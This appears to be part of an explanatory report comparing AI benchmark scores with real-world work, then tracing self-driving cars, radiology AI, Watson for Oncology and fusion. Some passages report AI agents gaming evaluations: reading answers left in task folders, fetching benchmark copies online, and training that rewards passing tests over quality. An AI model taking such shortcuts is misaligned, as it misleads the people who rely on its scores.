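This is good evidence of a gap between test scores and maintainers' scores, but weak evidence that the gap is growing. Maintainers' scores rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrank to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. In one of the three projects, maintainers' scores rose faster than the test scores.

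The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because they had one attempt and no feedback, while human programmers usually revise a patch after a maintainer comments. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems and doesn't claim that the models are incapable of writing acceptable code. The newest model in the study dates from 2025, so current models might do better.

### Work that a client would accept

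The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 projects from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields including animation, architecture, product design, audio and data analysis. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* reports that the median project took 11.5 hours of human work and the median price was $200, though a few large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. They count a project as automated if they judge that a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good.

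When the benchmark launched in October 2025, the best agent automated six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Scores have risen since, according to Scale Labs' July 2026 leaderboard.

| Agent | Projects automated |
|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch) | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The best score therefore rose sixfold in nine months. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives a slightly higher latest score of 16.1%. Part of the increase came from more spending and better agent programs. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the limit was $50 for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, and $150 for Fable 5 because its tokens cost more. A second agent also criticised the newer agents' work and sent it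 back for revision.

If Fable 5 spent the full $150 limit on every project, each accepted project would cost about $950, more than the average freelancer charged. The true figure is lower because many projects cost less than the limit, but neither figure includes the cost of having someone find the good work among the failures.

Good work can be difficult to identify. One client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture from an image generator, and an evaluator had to open the 3D file to notice that its model of the room was crude and misshapen.

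The Center for AI Safety tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge until the judge accepted the same share of four older models' projects as humans had, 3.3%. The judge then accepted 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, when humans had accepted 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, when humans had accepted 8.33%. The judge ranked the models in nearly the right order but exaggerated the improvement from the older models to Opus 4.8, which was almost sixfold by its scores and two and a half times by the human scores. Other benchmarks that use AI judges may exaggerate progress in the same way.

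### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's estimates for its own research come from work that its staff needed done. Its agents' success rate on two- to four-hour tasks doubled to 46%, but this doesn't contradict Naam's more pessimistic reading of the data, because 46% is still far below his threshold of 80%. That threshold is more useful to a manager who wants to leave an agent alone with a task, though the success rate for each range of task lengths is better for detecting progress below 80%.

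The same data also give a rough estimate of how far agents' performance on real research lags behind their performance on the benchmark. The agents' 50% horizons on OpenAI's research tasks were about 50 minutes in March 2026 and a little over two hours in October. METR's chart reached close to those levels in February and April 2025, so performance on the research tasks was about a year behind in March and a year and a half behind in October. The errors in both sets of figures are too large to show that the lag is growing, but a lag of at least several months is likely.

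### Why scores and real work differ

Developers can use reinforcement learning to train a model on any task that a program can grade. Kwa points out in METR's note that this makes it hard to write an automatically graded test that doesn't overestimate real-world ability, because the test's tasks would have to be more realistic than the ones AI companies use for training. For example, a model might practise on thousands of software problems and earn a reward whenever its patch passes the tests. It would learn to fix bugs, but the reward would do little to teach it to write code that a maintainer finds easy to read. METR's results with maintainers are consistent with this.

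Benchmark tasks also tend to come with everything needed to solve them. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, reviewed three benchmarks of office and freelance work, including the Remote Labor Index. They expect AI systems with better scores to be more useful, but they don't think a high score would mean AI could take over a whole profession, because the tasks are too self-contained. For instance, the Remote Labor Index excludes work that involves talking to the client.

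Another benchmark from Scale Labs tests whether agents notice that they lack information and ask a person for it. GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only about 20% of the tasks, even with three attempts. The agents did worse on software engineering, where they tended to make confident assumptions, than on database queries, where they more easily recognised gaps in a company's own definitions.

Some errors are in the benchmarks themselves. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, which The Decoder describes in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed. It found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark) had tests that reject correct solutions, which makes models look worse than they are. It also found that leading models had seen some of the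 problems in training, which makes them look better than they are.

OpenAI later found similar faults in another coding benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* traces them to how people work on open-source projects. Programmers discuss a problem at length, so the written description may leave out what they agreed. They then write tests for the particular solution they chose. A test might require the exact error message the original programmer used, even though the description never mentioned it.

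METR's study assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests, but the audit of SWE-bench Verified calls that assumption into question. If the tests often reject valid patches, the true gap between test results and maintainers' decisions could be smaller than METR measured. METR checked 31 failed patches for 27 problems, and maintainers found a valid patch for only one problem. Correcting for this barely changed the result, but 27 problems from three projects is a small sample.

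Agents can also find the answers. In the Princeton study, the folder available to agents for each GAIA task originally contained the correct answer, and many agents went directly to websites that host copies of the benchmark. The researchers removed the answers and blocked common copies before producing their final results. A score that includes such shortcuts is weak evidence of how an agent would handle a question with no published answer.

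### Differences between kinds of work

Horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, according to Kwa. Horizons are much shorter for operating a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models perceive images poorly. If the 40- to 100-fold gap METR found still held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon in software would correspond to 7 to 18 minutes on these screen-based tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

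In some fields, the length of a task is a poor guide to whether a model can do it. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates stay level or rise slightly as projects get longer. The Center for AI Safety explains that agents still can't do some jobs that a professional can do quickly, such as transcribing music, but can produce in minutes digital art that would take a person hours. OpenAI similarly found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success rate on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid programming jobs. Kwa says he still doesn't know why.

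A forecaster therefore can't use METR's trend and the time a job takes a person to predict the year in which AI will be able to do it. The method has some support for software, but for much of the work on the Remote Labor Index it would wrongly predict both when AI will be able to do each job and which jobs it will be able to do first.

### Benchmark gains that carried over

Workers' own judgements are some of the optimists' best evidence. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of how AI performed on over 6,000 tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations. They found that AI mostly improved gradually across many kinds of task, rather than in sudden jumps on a few. It would be surprising for workers to see such broad improvement if progress came only from training on gradable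 tests. But the study covers only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so it leaves out much of the work where agents are weakest.

Maintainers saw some progress too. METR found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mainly in code quality, which the SWE-bench tests don't measure.

Benchmarks can also understate what a model can do. CORE-Bench tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. According to Princeton University's *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.5 did far better when researchers ran it in Anthropic's program Claude Code instead of the program they had been using, especially after they corrected a few grading errors by hand. They then declared the benchmark solved, though the model hadn't changed.

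Early scores on the Remote Labor Index may have been low simply because scores for whole projects lag behind progress on their parts. A client rejects a project if any important part of it is bad. If a project has ten parts and an agent does each one acceptably 69% of the time, the agent will complete about 2.5% of projects, which was the best score in October 2025. At 83% per part, it will complete about 16%, and at 95%, about 60%. Steady progress on the parts can therefore leave the score near zero for a long time and then raise it quickly.

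This works only if all the parts improve. If the agent does nine parts perfectly but succeeds at the tenth only 20% of the time, it can complete at most 20% of projects. A company may still save money by giving the tenth part to a person, if it can separate that part from the rest.

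## Self-driving cars from first demonstrations to paid service

Engineers have been demonstrating self-driving cars for forty years, and companies have been predicting when they would arrive since about 2012. Waymo now gives more than half a million paid rides a week without a human driver. Self-driving cars therefore provide an unusually long record of what happens between a good demonstration and routine use.

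### From a van in Pittsburgh to the desert races

In 1986, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University fitted a Chevrolet van with cameras and computers and had it drive itself slowly along paths and roads. In 1995, a later Carnegie Mellon car steered itself for 98.2% of a 2,849-mile trip across the United States, while the researchers worked the accelerator and brakes. That was close to 99%, or "two nines" of reliability, but people still had to steer for about 52 miles.

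In 2004, DARPA, the US military's research agency, offered $1 million for a vehicle that could cross 142 miles of the Mojave Desert without a driver. The best entry, from Carnegie Mellon, got a little over 7 miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles finished a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University won the $2 million prize.

Extending the trend from those two results would have put cars at 400,000 miles between serious mistakes, the human rate that Patel cites, by about 2010. But the desert course had no ordinary traffic, and DARPA gave the teams the route as a list of closely spaced coordinates. In 2007, DARPA moved the race to a disused air force base, where the vehicles had to obey traffic rules among other moving cars but still met no pedestrians, cyclists or traffic lights. Six of the 11 finalists completed the course, this time with Carnegie Mellon in first place.

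Google hired several leaders of these teams and in 2009 started a secret self-driving project, which became Waymo in 2016. The ride that impressed Karpathy took place about midway between those dates, on real streets around Palo Alto.

### Dated forecasts and what came of them

Musk's early forecasts for Tesla were among many about self-driving cars. The table lists some others by people who led self-driving programmes.

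| Forecaster | Year | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergey Brin, Google | 2012 | Ordinary people can use the cars within five years | Selected riders in Phoenix from 2017, with a driver at the wheel; driverless rides for the public there from October 2020 |
| Chris Urmson, Google | 2015 | His 11-year-old son won't need a driving licence at 16 | People still need licences |
| Mark Fields, Ford | 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel or pedals in 2021 | Ford gave up on the project in 2022 |
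| John Zimmer, Lyft | 2016 | Most Lyft rides will be in self-driving cars within five years | Lyft sold its self-driving unit in 2021 |
| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2016 | A car drives itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla missed the date |
| John Krafcik, Waymo | 2018 | Up to 20,000 Jaguars within two years of production, enough for a million trips a day | About 500,000 trips a week in March 2026 |
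| Elon Musk, Tesla | 2025 | Robotaxis available to half the US population by the end of the year | Service in two metropolitan areas, with staff in the cars |

Brin's forecast came closest, at about three years early if we count only rides without a driver. Forecasts about scale missed by much more. Krafcik forecast a million trips a day, or seven million a week, which is 14 times what Waymo had reached eight years later.

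These people all had products to promote, and people remember bold forecasts, so the table exaggerates how wrong the average expert was. But governments were too optimistic as well. China aimed to have carmakers mass-producing self-driving cars for the public by the end of 2025. Its regulators became more cautious after a crash in March 2025 killed three students in a car with assisted driving. In late 2025 they approved plans from only two of nine carmakers. Both plans were for taxis on a few stretches of highway, and the taxis may not change lanes under computer control.

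### Companies that gave up

By 2018, California had authorised 60 manufacturers besides Waymo to test self-driving cars with a safety driver on board (Coren, 2018, *California Will Allow One Company to Ditch Humans for Self-Driving Cars*). Many of the best-funded programmes of that period have since closed.

Uber was one of the first big companies to leave the field. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona although a safety driver was at the wheel. Uber resumed testing, but in December 2020 it agreed to hand its self-driving unit to Aurora, a company Urmson had co-founded, and to invest $400 million in Aurora. Uber had promised investors an adjusted profit in 2021 and was getting rid of businesses that lost money.

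Argo AI, which Ford and Volkswagen backed, closed in October 2022. Ford's chief executive, Jim Farley, said that profitable, fully autonomous vehicles at scale were "a long way off" and that Ford wouldn't necessarily have to develop the technology itself. Ford moved its money to systems that assist a human driver.

Cruise, majority-owned by General Motors, got much further. On the same day in September 2021, California's Department of Motor Vehicles gave Cruise and Waymo permits to charge for autonomous services (California DMV, 2021). By 2023, Cruise had about 400 cars in San Francisco and 200 in Texas and Arizona, and investors had valued it at $30 billion. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car struck her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. California suspended Cruise's permits and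 accused the company of misrepresenting the safety of its cars. General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed the time and money needed to expand, as well as growing competition.

All three companies cited money or time rather than technical impossibility. But the technical problems added to the cost. A car that needs years more engineering before it can carry enough passengers to make a profit is a bad investment, even if it eventually works. Cruise also depended on regulators' trust, which it lost within weeks of a crash that a human driver had started.

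Some companies changed their goal instead of closing. Aurora switched from taxis to lorries, which spend most of their time on motorways. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Aurora plans to add 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026 and to have 30,000 on American highways by 2030. Waymo kept its taxis and abandoned its lorry programme in 2023.

### Waymo's growth

Waymo gave about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 (Oh, *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*). It passed 100,000 a week that August (Mathews, 2024, *Alphabet’s robo-taxi service hits a major new milestone after doubling ridership*), then reached 250,000 in April 2025 and 500,000 in March 2026 (InsideEVs, *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*).

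| Period | Weekly paid rides | Time per doubling | Weekly rides added per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | 50,000 to 100,000 | 3 months | 17,000 |
| August 2024 to April 2025 | 100,000 to 250,000 | 6 months | 19,000 |
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 250,000 to 500,000 | 11 months | 23,000 |

Tenfold growth in 22 months is very fast for a service that needs cars, depots and permits, but the growth was closer to linear than to exponential. Each doubling took about twice as long as the one before, and the number of rides added per month rose only slightly.

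Waymo's fleet grew from about 600 cars in 2020 to 2,000 in August 2025, doubling in just under three years on average. Its recall filings in November 2026 cover 4,488 cars, so the latest doubling took about 13 months. By late October 2026, Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas, according to UA.News' *Waymo to add nearly 250 square miles to robotaxi service areas*.

A new city adds few rides at first because Waymo starts by inviting a limited number of people. Selected riders in San Antonio took their first trips in February 2026, and Waymo opened the service there to everyone in October, according to its *From the road* (2026).

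### Whether rides grew after March 2026

In February, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company was on track for over a million rides a week by the end of 2026, as SVDaily's *Waymo Launches in Four New Cities* (2026) reports. But the company's published figure for weekly rides has hardly changed since March, and was still "more than 500,000" in late October.

The best evidence of what happened in between is the data Waymo must file with the California Public Utilities Commission. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) calculates weekly rides in the state from these filings. Rides reached 330,400 a week in April, fell to about 315,000 in June and averaged around 288,000 in July and August. In September they rose sharply to a record of about 357,000, but this was only 8% above April. The third-quarter total was 4.08 million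 rides, 3% fewer than in the second quarter.

Waymo stopped using freeways from May until the end of July, which probably explains much of the dip. But growth in California was already slowing in the first quarter, so the pause doesn't explain all of the slowdown. Rides in September were still 50% higher than a year earlier.

No comparable filings cover the rest of the country, but fleet size allows a rough estimate. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month*, reproduces a count of at least 3,800 cars on 1 September, about 2,100 of them in the San Francisco and Los Angeles areas. California's 357,000 weekly rides come to about 170 per car. If the other 1,700 cars were just as busy, Waymo would have given almost 650,000 rides a week in September. That is probably too high, since many of the cars outside California were in cities where the service had just opened.

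Herger's own estimate of four million rides a month, or more than 900,000 a week, can't be right. Herger assumes 1.4 million monthly rides in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, but the filings show a monthly average of less than 1.3 million for all of California in July and August.

So weekly rides probably grew between March and September, by up to about 30%, after doubling in the previous eleven months. A machine-written forecast from the forecasting service FutureSearch puts the next official figure, early in 2027, at about 650,000, with a 10% chance that it will exceed 880,000. Mawakana's target of a million therefore looks very likely to be missed, as earlier target dates were.

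### Empty miles

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, 18% more than in the second, although they gave fewer rides. They carried no passengers for 47.9% of those miles, up from 41.1%. The average ride was 4.25 miles, but the cars drove about 8.2 miles for every ride, up from 6.7.

Hubbard suggests that Waymo may have added cars faster than customers, sent cars to prepare new areas, or distributed them badly while freeways were only partly open. If the company was preparing new areas, the empty miles are an investment that could earn a return in 2027. If it had too many cars, demand rather than technology has begun to limit its growth, at least at current prices. The filings don't show which of these happened.

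### The people who help the cars

Karpathy suspects that driverless cars depend on more people than passengers realise. He says companies may have "moved them to somewhere where you can't see them", though he told Patel he didn't know the details of Waymo's system.

Waymo's remote staff mostly advise a car rather than steer it. For example, when a car can't determine which lane to take, it can stop and request help, and a person chooses the lane or draws a path for it. California's filings now show that remote staff helped stopped cars 161,824 times in the third quarter, about four times per hundred rides or once every 206 miles.

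The cars need help often, but providing it takes far less work than driving them. At that rate, some 2,100 cars make about 1,760 stops a day that need help. If each took a person five minutes, the total would be 147 hours a day, or about 18 eight-hour shifts. The actual staff must be larger, because people have to be on duty before a car needs help, and Waymo also needs workers to clean, charge and retrieve the cars.

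The rate of remote help stayed at 4.9 stops per thousand miles from the second quarter to the third. If this continues, Waymo's remote staff will have to grow in proportion to its mileage, and poor phone coverage could limit where it operates. One quarter is a short test, though, and the cars may have been learning new areas at the same time.

### Mapped and bounded areas

A car with Level 4 automation needs no driver within defined areas and conditions, while a Level 5 car can drive itself anywhere a person could drive. Waymo's cars are Level 4. The company maps streets in detail, updates the maps for changes such as roadworks, and decides which roads the cars may use.

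The service areas that Herger lists total roughly 1,600 square miles, ranging from about 50 each in Dallas, Houston, San Diego and Tampa to 350 in Phoenix. Waymo announced nearly 250 more in October (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Together, these areas cover about 0.05 per cent of US land but contain a much larger share of the population.

A service limited to certain areas can be useful and profitable, as buses and ordinary city taxis are, but each new area needs mapping, testing and often a permit. Growth depends largely on how much work each new city takes compared with the last. Waymo opened four cities at once in February and three more in September, which suggests that the work per city has fallen, though the company has published little about how much.

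### Crash comparisons with human drivers

Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo claims its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that injure someone than human drivers do. The company's researchers have published earlier versions of this comparison in scientific journals.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covers driving without a human at the wheel in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin up to January 2025. It takes Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must send to the federal government. For the human rate, it uses police reports and mileage from the same areas, counts only surface streets, and gives more weight to the places where Waymo drives most. It also allows for injury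 crashes that people never report to the police.

Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections. They also had 85% fewer crashes with a suspected serious injury or death, but there were so few of these that the confidence interval runs from 39% to 99%.

Another study, by Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re, used liability claims over 25.3 million miles. Injury claims were 92% lower than for human drivers, and property damage claims were 88% lower. Liability claims are a useful check because they depend on who was responsible, while a crash count also includes crashes in which another car hits a stationary Waymo from behind.

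Waymo employees took part in both studies, so independent replication would be valuable. But modest errors in the human benchmark would not close the gap. For the kind of driving the studies cover, there is strong evidence that Waymo's cars injure fewer people. The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo has probably passed the 275 million miles in the RAND calculation, but that calculation applies only if there are no deaths, and Waymo cars have been in fatal crashes caused by other drivers.

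California's data also show improvement. Waymo reported 201 collisions in the third quarter, counting even the slightest contact, down from 291 in the second. The rate fell to 6.0 per million miles, the lowest in seven quarters. According to Land Line, Waymo was involved in 536 of the 572 autonomous-vehicle crashes reported in the state in 2026 up to 19 November. That share mainly reflects how much more Waymo drives than its competitors, and comparing their safety would require each company's mileage.

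### Fixes that didn't hold

Waymo has done much worse with freeway construction zones than the engineers in the long-tail example, who fixed every unusual situation perfectly the first time they saw it.

Waymo opened freeways to its California passengers in November 2025. In May 2026, it stopped using them after cars drove into closed construction zones, and in June it recalled nearly 3,900 cars. Such recalls are usually software updates. Freeway rides resumed at the end of July. Between 1 October and 6 November, eight cars again failed to recognise closed lanes, according to Tiền Phong's *Taxi không người lái lại mắc 2 lỗi an toàn lớn*, which describes Waymo's recall filing. On 6 November, the company restricted where its software could drive, and three days later three more cars entered a closed lane.

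California's motor vehicle department banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November after incidents in construction zones, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). The department also cited a car that tried to pass police vehicles that were deliberately slowing traffic. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets. The company says its cars entered closed lanes eleven times without causing a collision or injury. The published comparison of Waymo's cars with human drivers covers only surface streets, so it doesn't show that the cars are safe on freeways.

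Waymo has had a similar problem with school buses. In December 2025, it recalled about 3,000 cars because some had passed stopped buses with flashing red lights. In November 2026, the federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's fix had worked. Most of the violations happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. NHTSA and the federal accident investigators are also examining a crash in January in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica.

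One of the November recalls arose from a small gap in a car's understanding. In May, a car stopped correctly when a police officer at an intersection signalled it to wait. Passing vehicles then blocked its view of the officer, and once they had gone, the car drove off without permission and hit another vehicle. It had recognised the signal but did not keep obeying it after losing sight of the officer. A human driver would know to keep waiting without having practised that exact situation.

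Weather also limits the service. Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its cars were driving into flooded streets, and later recalled more than 3,000 cars over standing water. In 2025, Waymo described snow as a continuing challenge. This winter will test the cars in Denver, where Waymo opened to the public in September 2026.

California has also changed its rules to let police cite driverless cars for traffic violations. Emergency officials can order a company to clear its cars from an area within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. The state has set new standards for remote staff, so it now regulates them as part of the driving system.

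### What a car costs and earns

Karpathy said in 2025 that Waymo had few cars because they weren't economical. Published figures aren't good enough to show whether this is still true, but they give some idea of the problem.

Sacra, an investment research firm, estimates that Waymo's revenue was running at $355 million a year in February 2026. Waymo was then giving more than 400,000 rides a week, according to WLRN's *Waymo's robotaxis now being dispatched in 10 major U.S. markets* (2026), so the average ride brought in at most about $17. If 4,000 cars gave 500,000 rides a week at that price, each would bring in roughly $110,000 a year.

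Waymo's newest vehicle, a minivan called the Ojai, has 13 cameras, six radars and four lidars, which measure distance with lasers. An investor summary, Rallies' *Alphabet Guides $180B CapEx After 31% EPS Gain*, reports an estimated cost of $75,000 and 42% fewer sensors than the previous system. If the cost estimate is right, a car earns more than its purchase price in a year, and the hardware isn't the main obstacle to profit. Waymo also has to pay for charging, cleaning, repairs, insurance, depots, remote staff and engineers. Some of these costs grow with every mile driven, including miles without passengers.

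Waymo raised $16 billion early in 2026, equal to 45 years of revenue at the rate Sacra estimates. Investors are paying for expected growth, as they did with Cruise.

### Tesla's different approach

Tesla relies on cameras and has tried to build software that can drive almost anywhere, using data from the millions of cars it has sold. Karpathy, who used to lead this work, thinks Tesla's strategy is more scalable than Waymo's and expects the industry to end up looking more like Tesla.

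By September 2026, Tesla offered driverless rides in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to dpa-AFX's *Waymo Expands Robotaxi Service To Denver, San Diego And Tampa* (2026). Lambert's comparison implies that Tesla's Houston service area covered about 250 square miles in late October, while Herger gives about 50 for Waymo's there in September. This difference gives Karpathy's view some support, but the size of a service area doesn't show how many cars are available or how often they crash.

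Tesla has also launched the Cybercab, a two-seat car built for this service, in Austin. NHTSA opened an investigation a day later, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Waymo argues that fully autonomous cars need several kinds of sensor to be safe at scale.

Some sceptics had treated Tesla as proof that more data and bigger networks wouldn't solve driving, because it had more of both than anyone else and still needed a driver in every car. Its driverless service weakens that argument but doesn't refute it, because Tesla also limits the service to certain areas. Tesla's defenders reply that the computers in its cars have too little memory to run larger models, so the effect of scale hasn't been fairly tested. Sceptics answer that the company could easily put better computers in a few test cars and would have every reason to show off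 the results.

### Two readings of the same history

Sceptics point to forty years of demonstrations and at least a decade of failed forecasts. In 2018, Waymo made agreements for up to 20,000 Jaguars and 62,000 Chrysler minivans, yet it had only about 2,000 cars in 2025. They ask why a company with a working product would deploy so few. To them, Waymo's reliance on remote staff and mapped areas suggests that the cars still can't handle rare situations by themselves, and that each new place will need costly special treatment. On this view, Waymo will keep losing money as it expands and may eventually shut down, as Cruise did, unless there is a research breakthrough.

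Karpathy's position is milder. He uses Waymo often and says that self-driving has begun to feel real, but he expects that making it economical and extending it to new places will take years of work.

Optimists see a technology that arrived several years late and then grew tenfold in under two years. They can point out that the fleet has more than doubled since the sceptics complained about its size, that Waymo's injury record is much better than that of human drivers, and that remote help is rare enough for a small staff to support many cars. They expect services in more cities, expansion overseas and cheaper cars in the next few years. Waymo is preparing to open in London and Munich.

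If Waymo gave about 600,000 rides a week in late 2026, the two readings would soon lead to very different numbers.

| Growth from late 2026 | Weekly rides in late 2028 | Weekly rides in late 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 600,000 | 600,000 |
| 23,000 more each month, as in 2025–26 | 1.2 million | 2 million |
| Doubling every year | 2.4 million | 19 million |

The slowdown since March fits the first two rows better than the third. But the freeway bans held Waymo back, and its fleet is still growing quickly, so a return to annual doubling is possible. If Waymo returns to freeways and the share of empty miles falls, optimists will have a much stronger case by the end of 2027. Another failed fix or a serious crash would strengthen the sceptics' case, as Cruise's history shows.

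Even if robotaxi mileage doubled every year, people would still do most of the driving in the United States for more than a decade. El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) puts Waymo's driving at about 50 million miles a quarter. Americans drive around 3.2 trillion miles a year, so Waymo accounts for about one mile in 16,000. It would need 13 doublings to reach half of all driving. That would take until about 2039 if its mileage doubled every year, or 2052 if it doubled every two years. In 2025, an interviewer asked the Waymo engineer Vincent Vanhoucke when robotaxis would do more of the country's driving than people, and he said he didn't know whether it would happen in his lifetime.

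## Other technologies that stalled before wide use, and some that did not

Self-driving cars reached paying customers years later than their makers promised. Some other technologies have taken even longer, and a few have arrived ahead of official forecasts. We can compare them by asking what was improving and how fast, what people forecast, what got in the way, and what has happened since.

### Radiology

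In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. A year later, the oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel also predicted that machine learning would soon put radiologists out of work (Medical Brief, *AI changing radiology, but not replacing human input*, 2025).

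Radiology software improved quickly. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Deena Mousa (2025) describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared over 700 AI products for radiology.

But demand for radiologists kept growing. In 2025, American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training posts in diagnostic radiology, 4% more than the year before, and the share of radiology jobs left unfilled was the highest ever. Average pay was $520,000, 48% more than in 2015, though most of that increase was inflation, since consumer prices rose by about 36% over the same period.

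Mousa gives three reasons why the forecast failed. One is that the products are less accurate in practice than in tests. Most look for a single problem in a single type of scan, and their accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points at a new hospital. One radiologist told her about software that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

The FDA also demands much stronger evidence for software that works without a doctor, and many malpractice insurers refuse to cover it.

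The third reason is that reading scans is only part of the job. A 2012 study found that staff radiologists at three hospitals spent 36% of their time interpreting images. If software did all of that instantly, each radiologist could handle about 1.6 times as many cases. Demand could grow by that much too. When American hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists worked much faster, and imaging per insured patient rose by 60% between 2000 and 2008. A reader of Mousa's article doubts that the 36% figure is still typical, because many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans.

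Wide use doesn't prove that a technology is useful. In 1998, the FDA approved an earlier generation of software, computer-aided detection, for breast scans, and the government later paid radiologists an extra $7 per scan to use it. By 2010, radiologists used it on about 74% of American breast scans. But a study of 430,000 scans found that clinics with the software carried out 20% more biopsies than clinics without it and detected no more cancers. The government stopped the extra payment in 2018.

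Newer software has done better. In Sweden's MASAI trial of more than 100,000 women, radiologists with AI support found 29% more breast cancers than pairs of radiologists without it, and did 44% less reading. About half of American radiologists now use AI in some way, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. They use it to decide which scans are urgent, improve images and summarise reports, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

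Hinton told the New York Times in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says the hospitals could already replace "a great deal of radiologists" with AI. If he is right, the law is now a bigger obstacle than the software, at least for routine scans.

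### Watson for Oncology

IBM's Watson program beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in February 2011, after about four years of work. IBM then turned to health care, which its chief executive called the company's "moonshot". IBM worked with specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering, a cancer hospital in New York, to build Watson for Oncology, which used a patient's details to rank possible treatments and help doctors choose one.

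Watson had improved rapidly at quiz questions, but it had no similar record of improvement in treating patients. Hospitals mostly measured how often the program agreed with their own doctors. It agreed in 93% of breast cancer cases at a hospital in Bangalore, but in only 49% of colon cancer cases at one in South Korea. Neither figure measures whether patients did better. A program that always agreed with the doctors would add little, and someone would still have to find out who was right whenever it disagreed.

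In 2018, the medical news site STAT reported that internal IBM documents described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations from Watson for Oncology. Specialists had trained the program on a small number of invented patients rather than real records. A separate Watson project at the MD Anderson cancer centre in Texas cost $62 million and ended before doctors used it to treat patients. IBM later dropped the program, Watson for Oncology, and in 2022 it sold much of its health business to an investment firm.

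Watson stalled partly because it couldn't reliably understand doctors' notes, which are full of abbreviations and gaps. Today's language models are much better at this. But a hospital would still need evidence that patients live longer when doctors follow the program's advice. Better software can't speed this up much, because cancer trials often have to follow patients for years.

### Nuclear fusion

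A fusion power plant would heat hydrogen until its nuclei joined together and released energy. The most common measure of progress is the triple product:

$$\text{triple product} = n \times T \times \tau$$

Here *n* is the density of the plasma (the hot gas), *T* is its temperature, and *τ* is its confinement time, which measures how slowly it loses heat. The table's data come from Wurzel and Hsu (2025), *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*. All the machines are tokamaks, which use magnetic fields to hold the plasma in a ring.

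| Machine | Year | Triple product (10¹⁸ keV·s/m³) |
|---|---|---|
| T-3, Soviet Union | 1969 | 0.02 |
| PLT, United States | 1976 | 3.2 |
| Alcator C, United States | 1984 | 120 |
| JET, Britain | 1991 | 610 |
| TFTR, United States | 1995 | 790 |
| JET, Britain | 2023 | 140 |
| ITER, France | 2039 (planned) | 7,400 |

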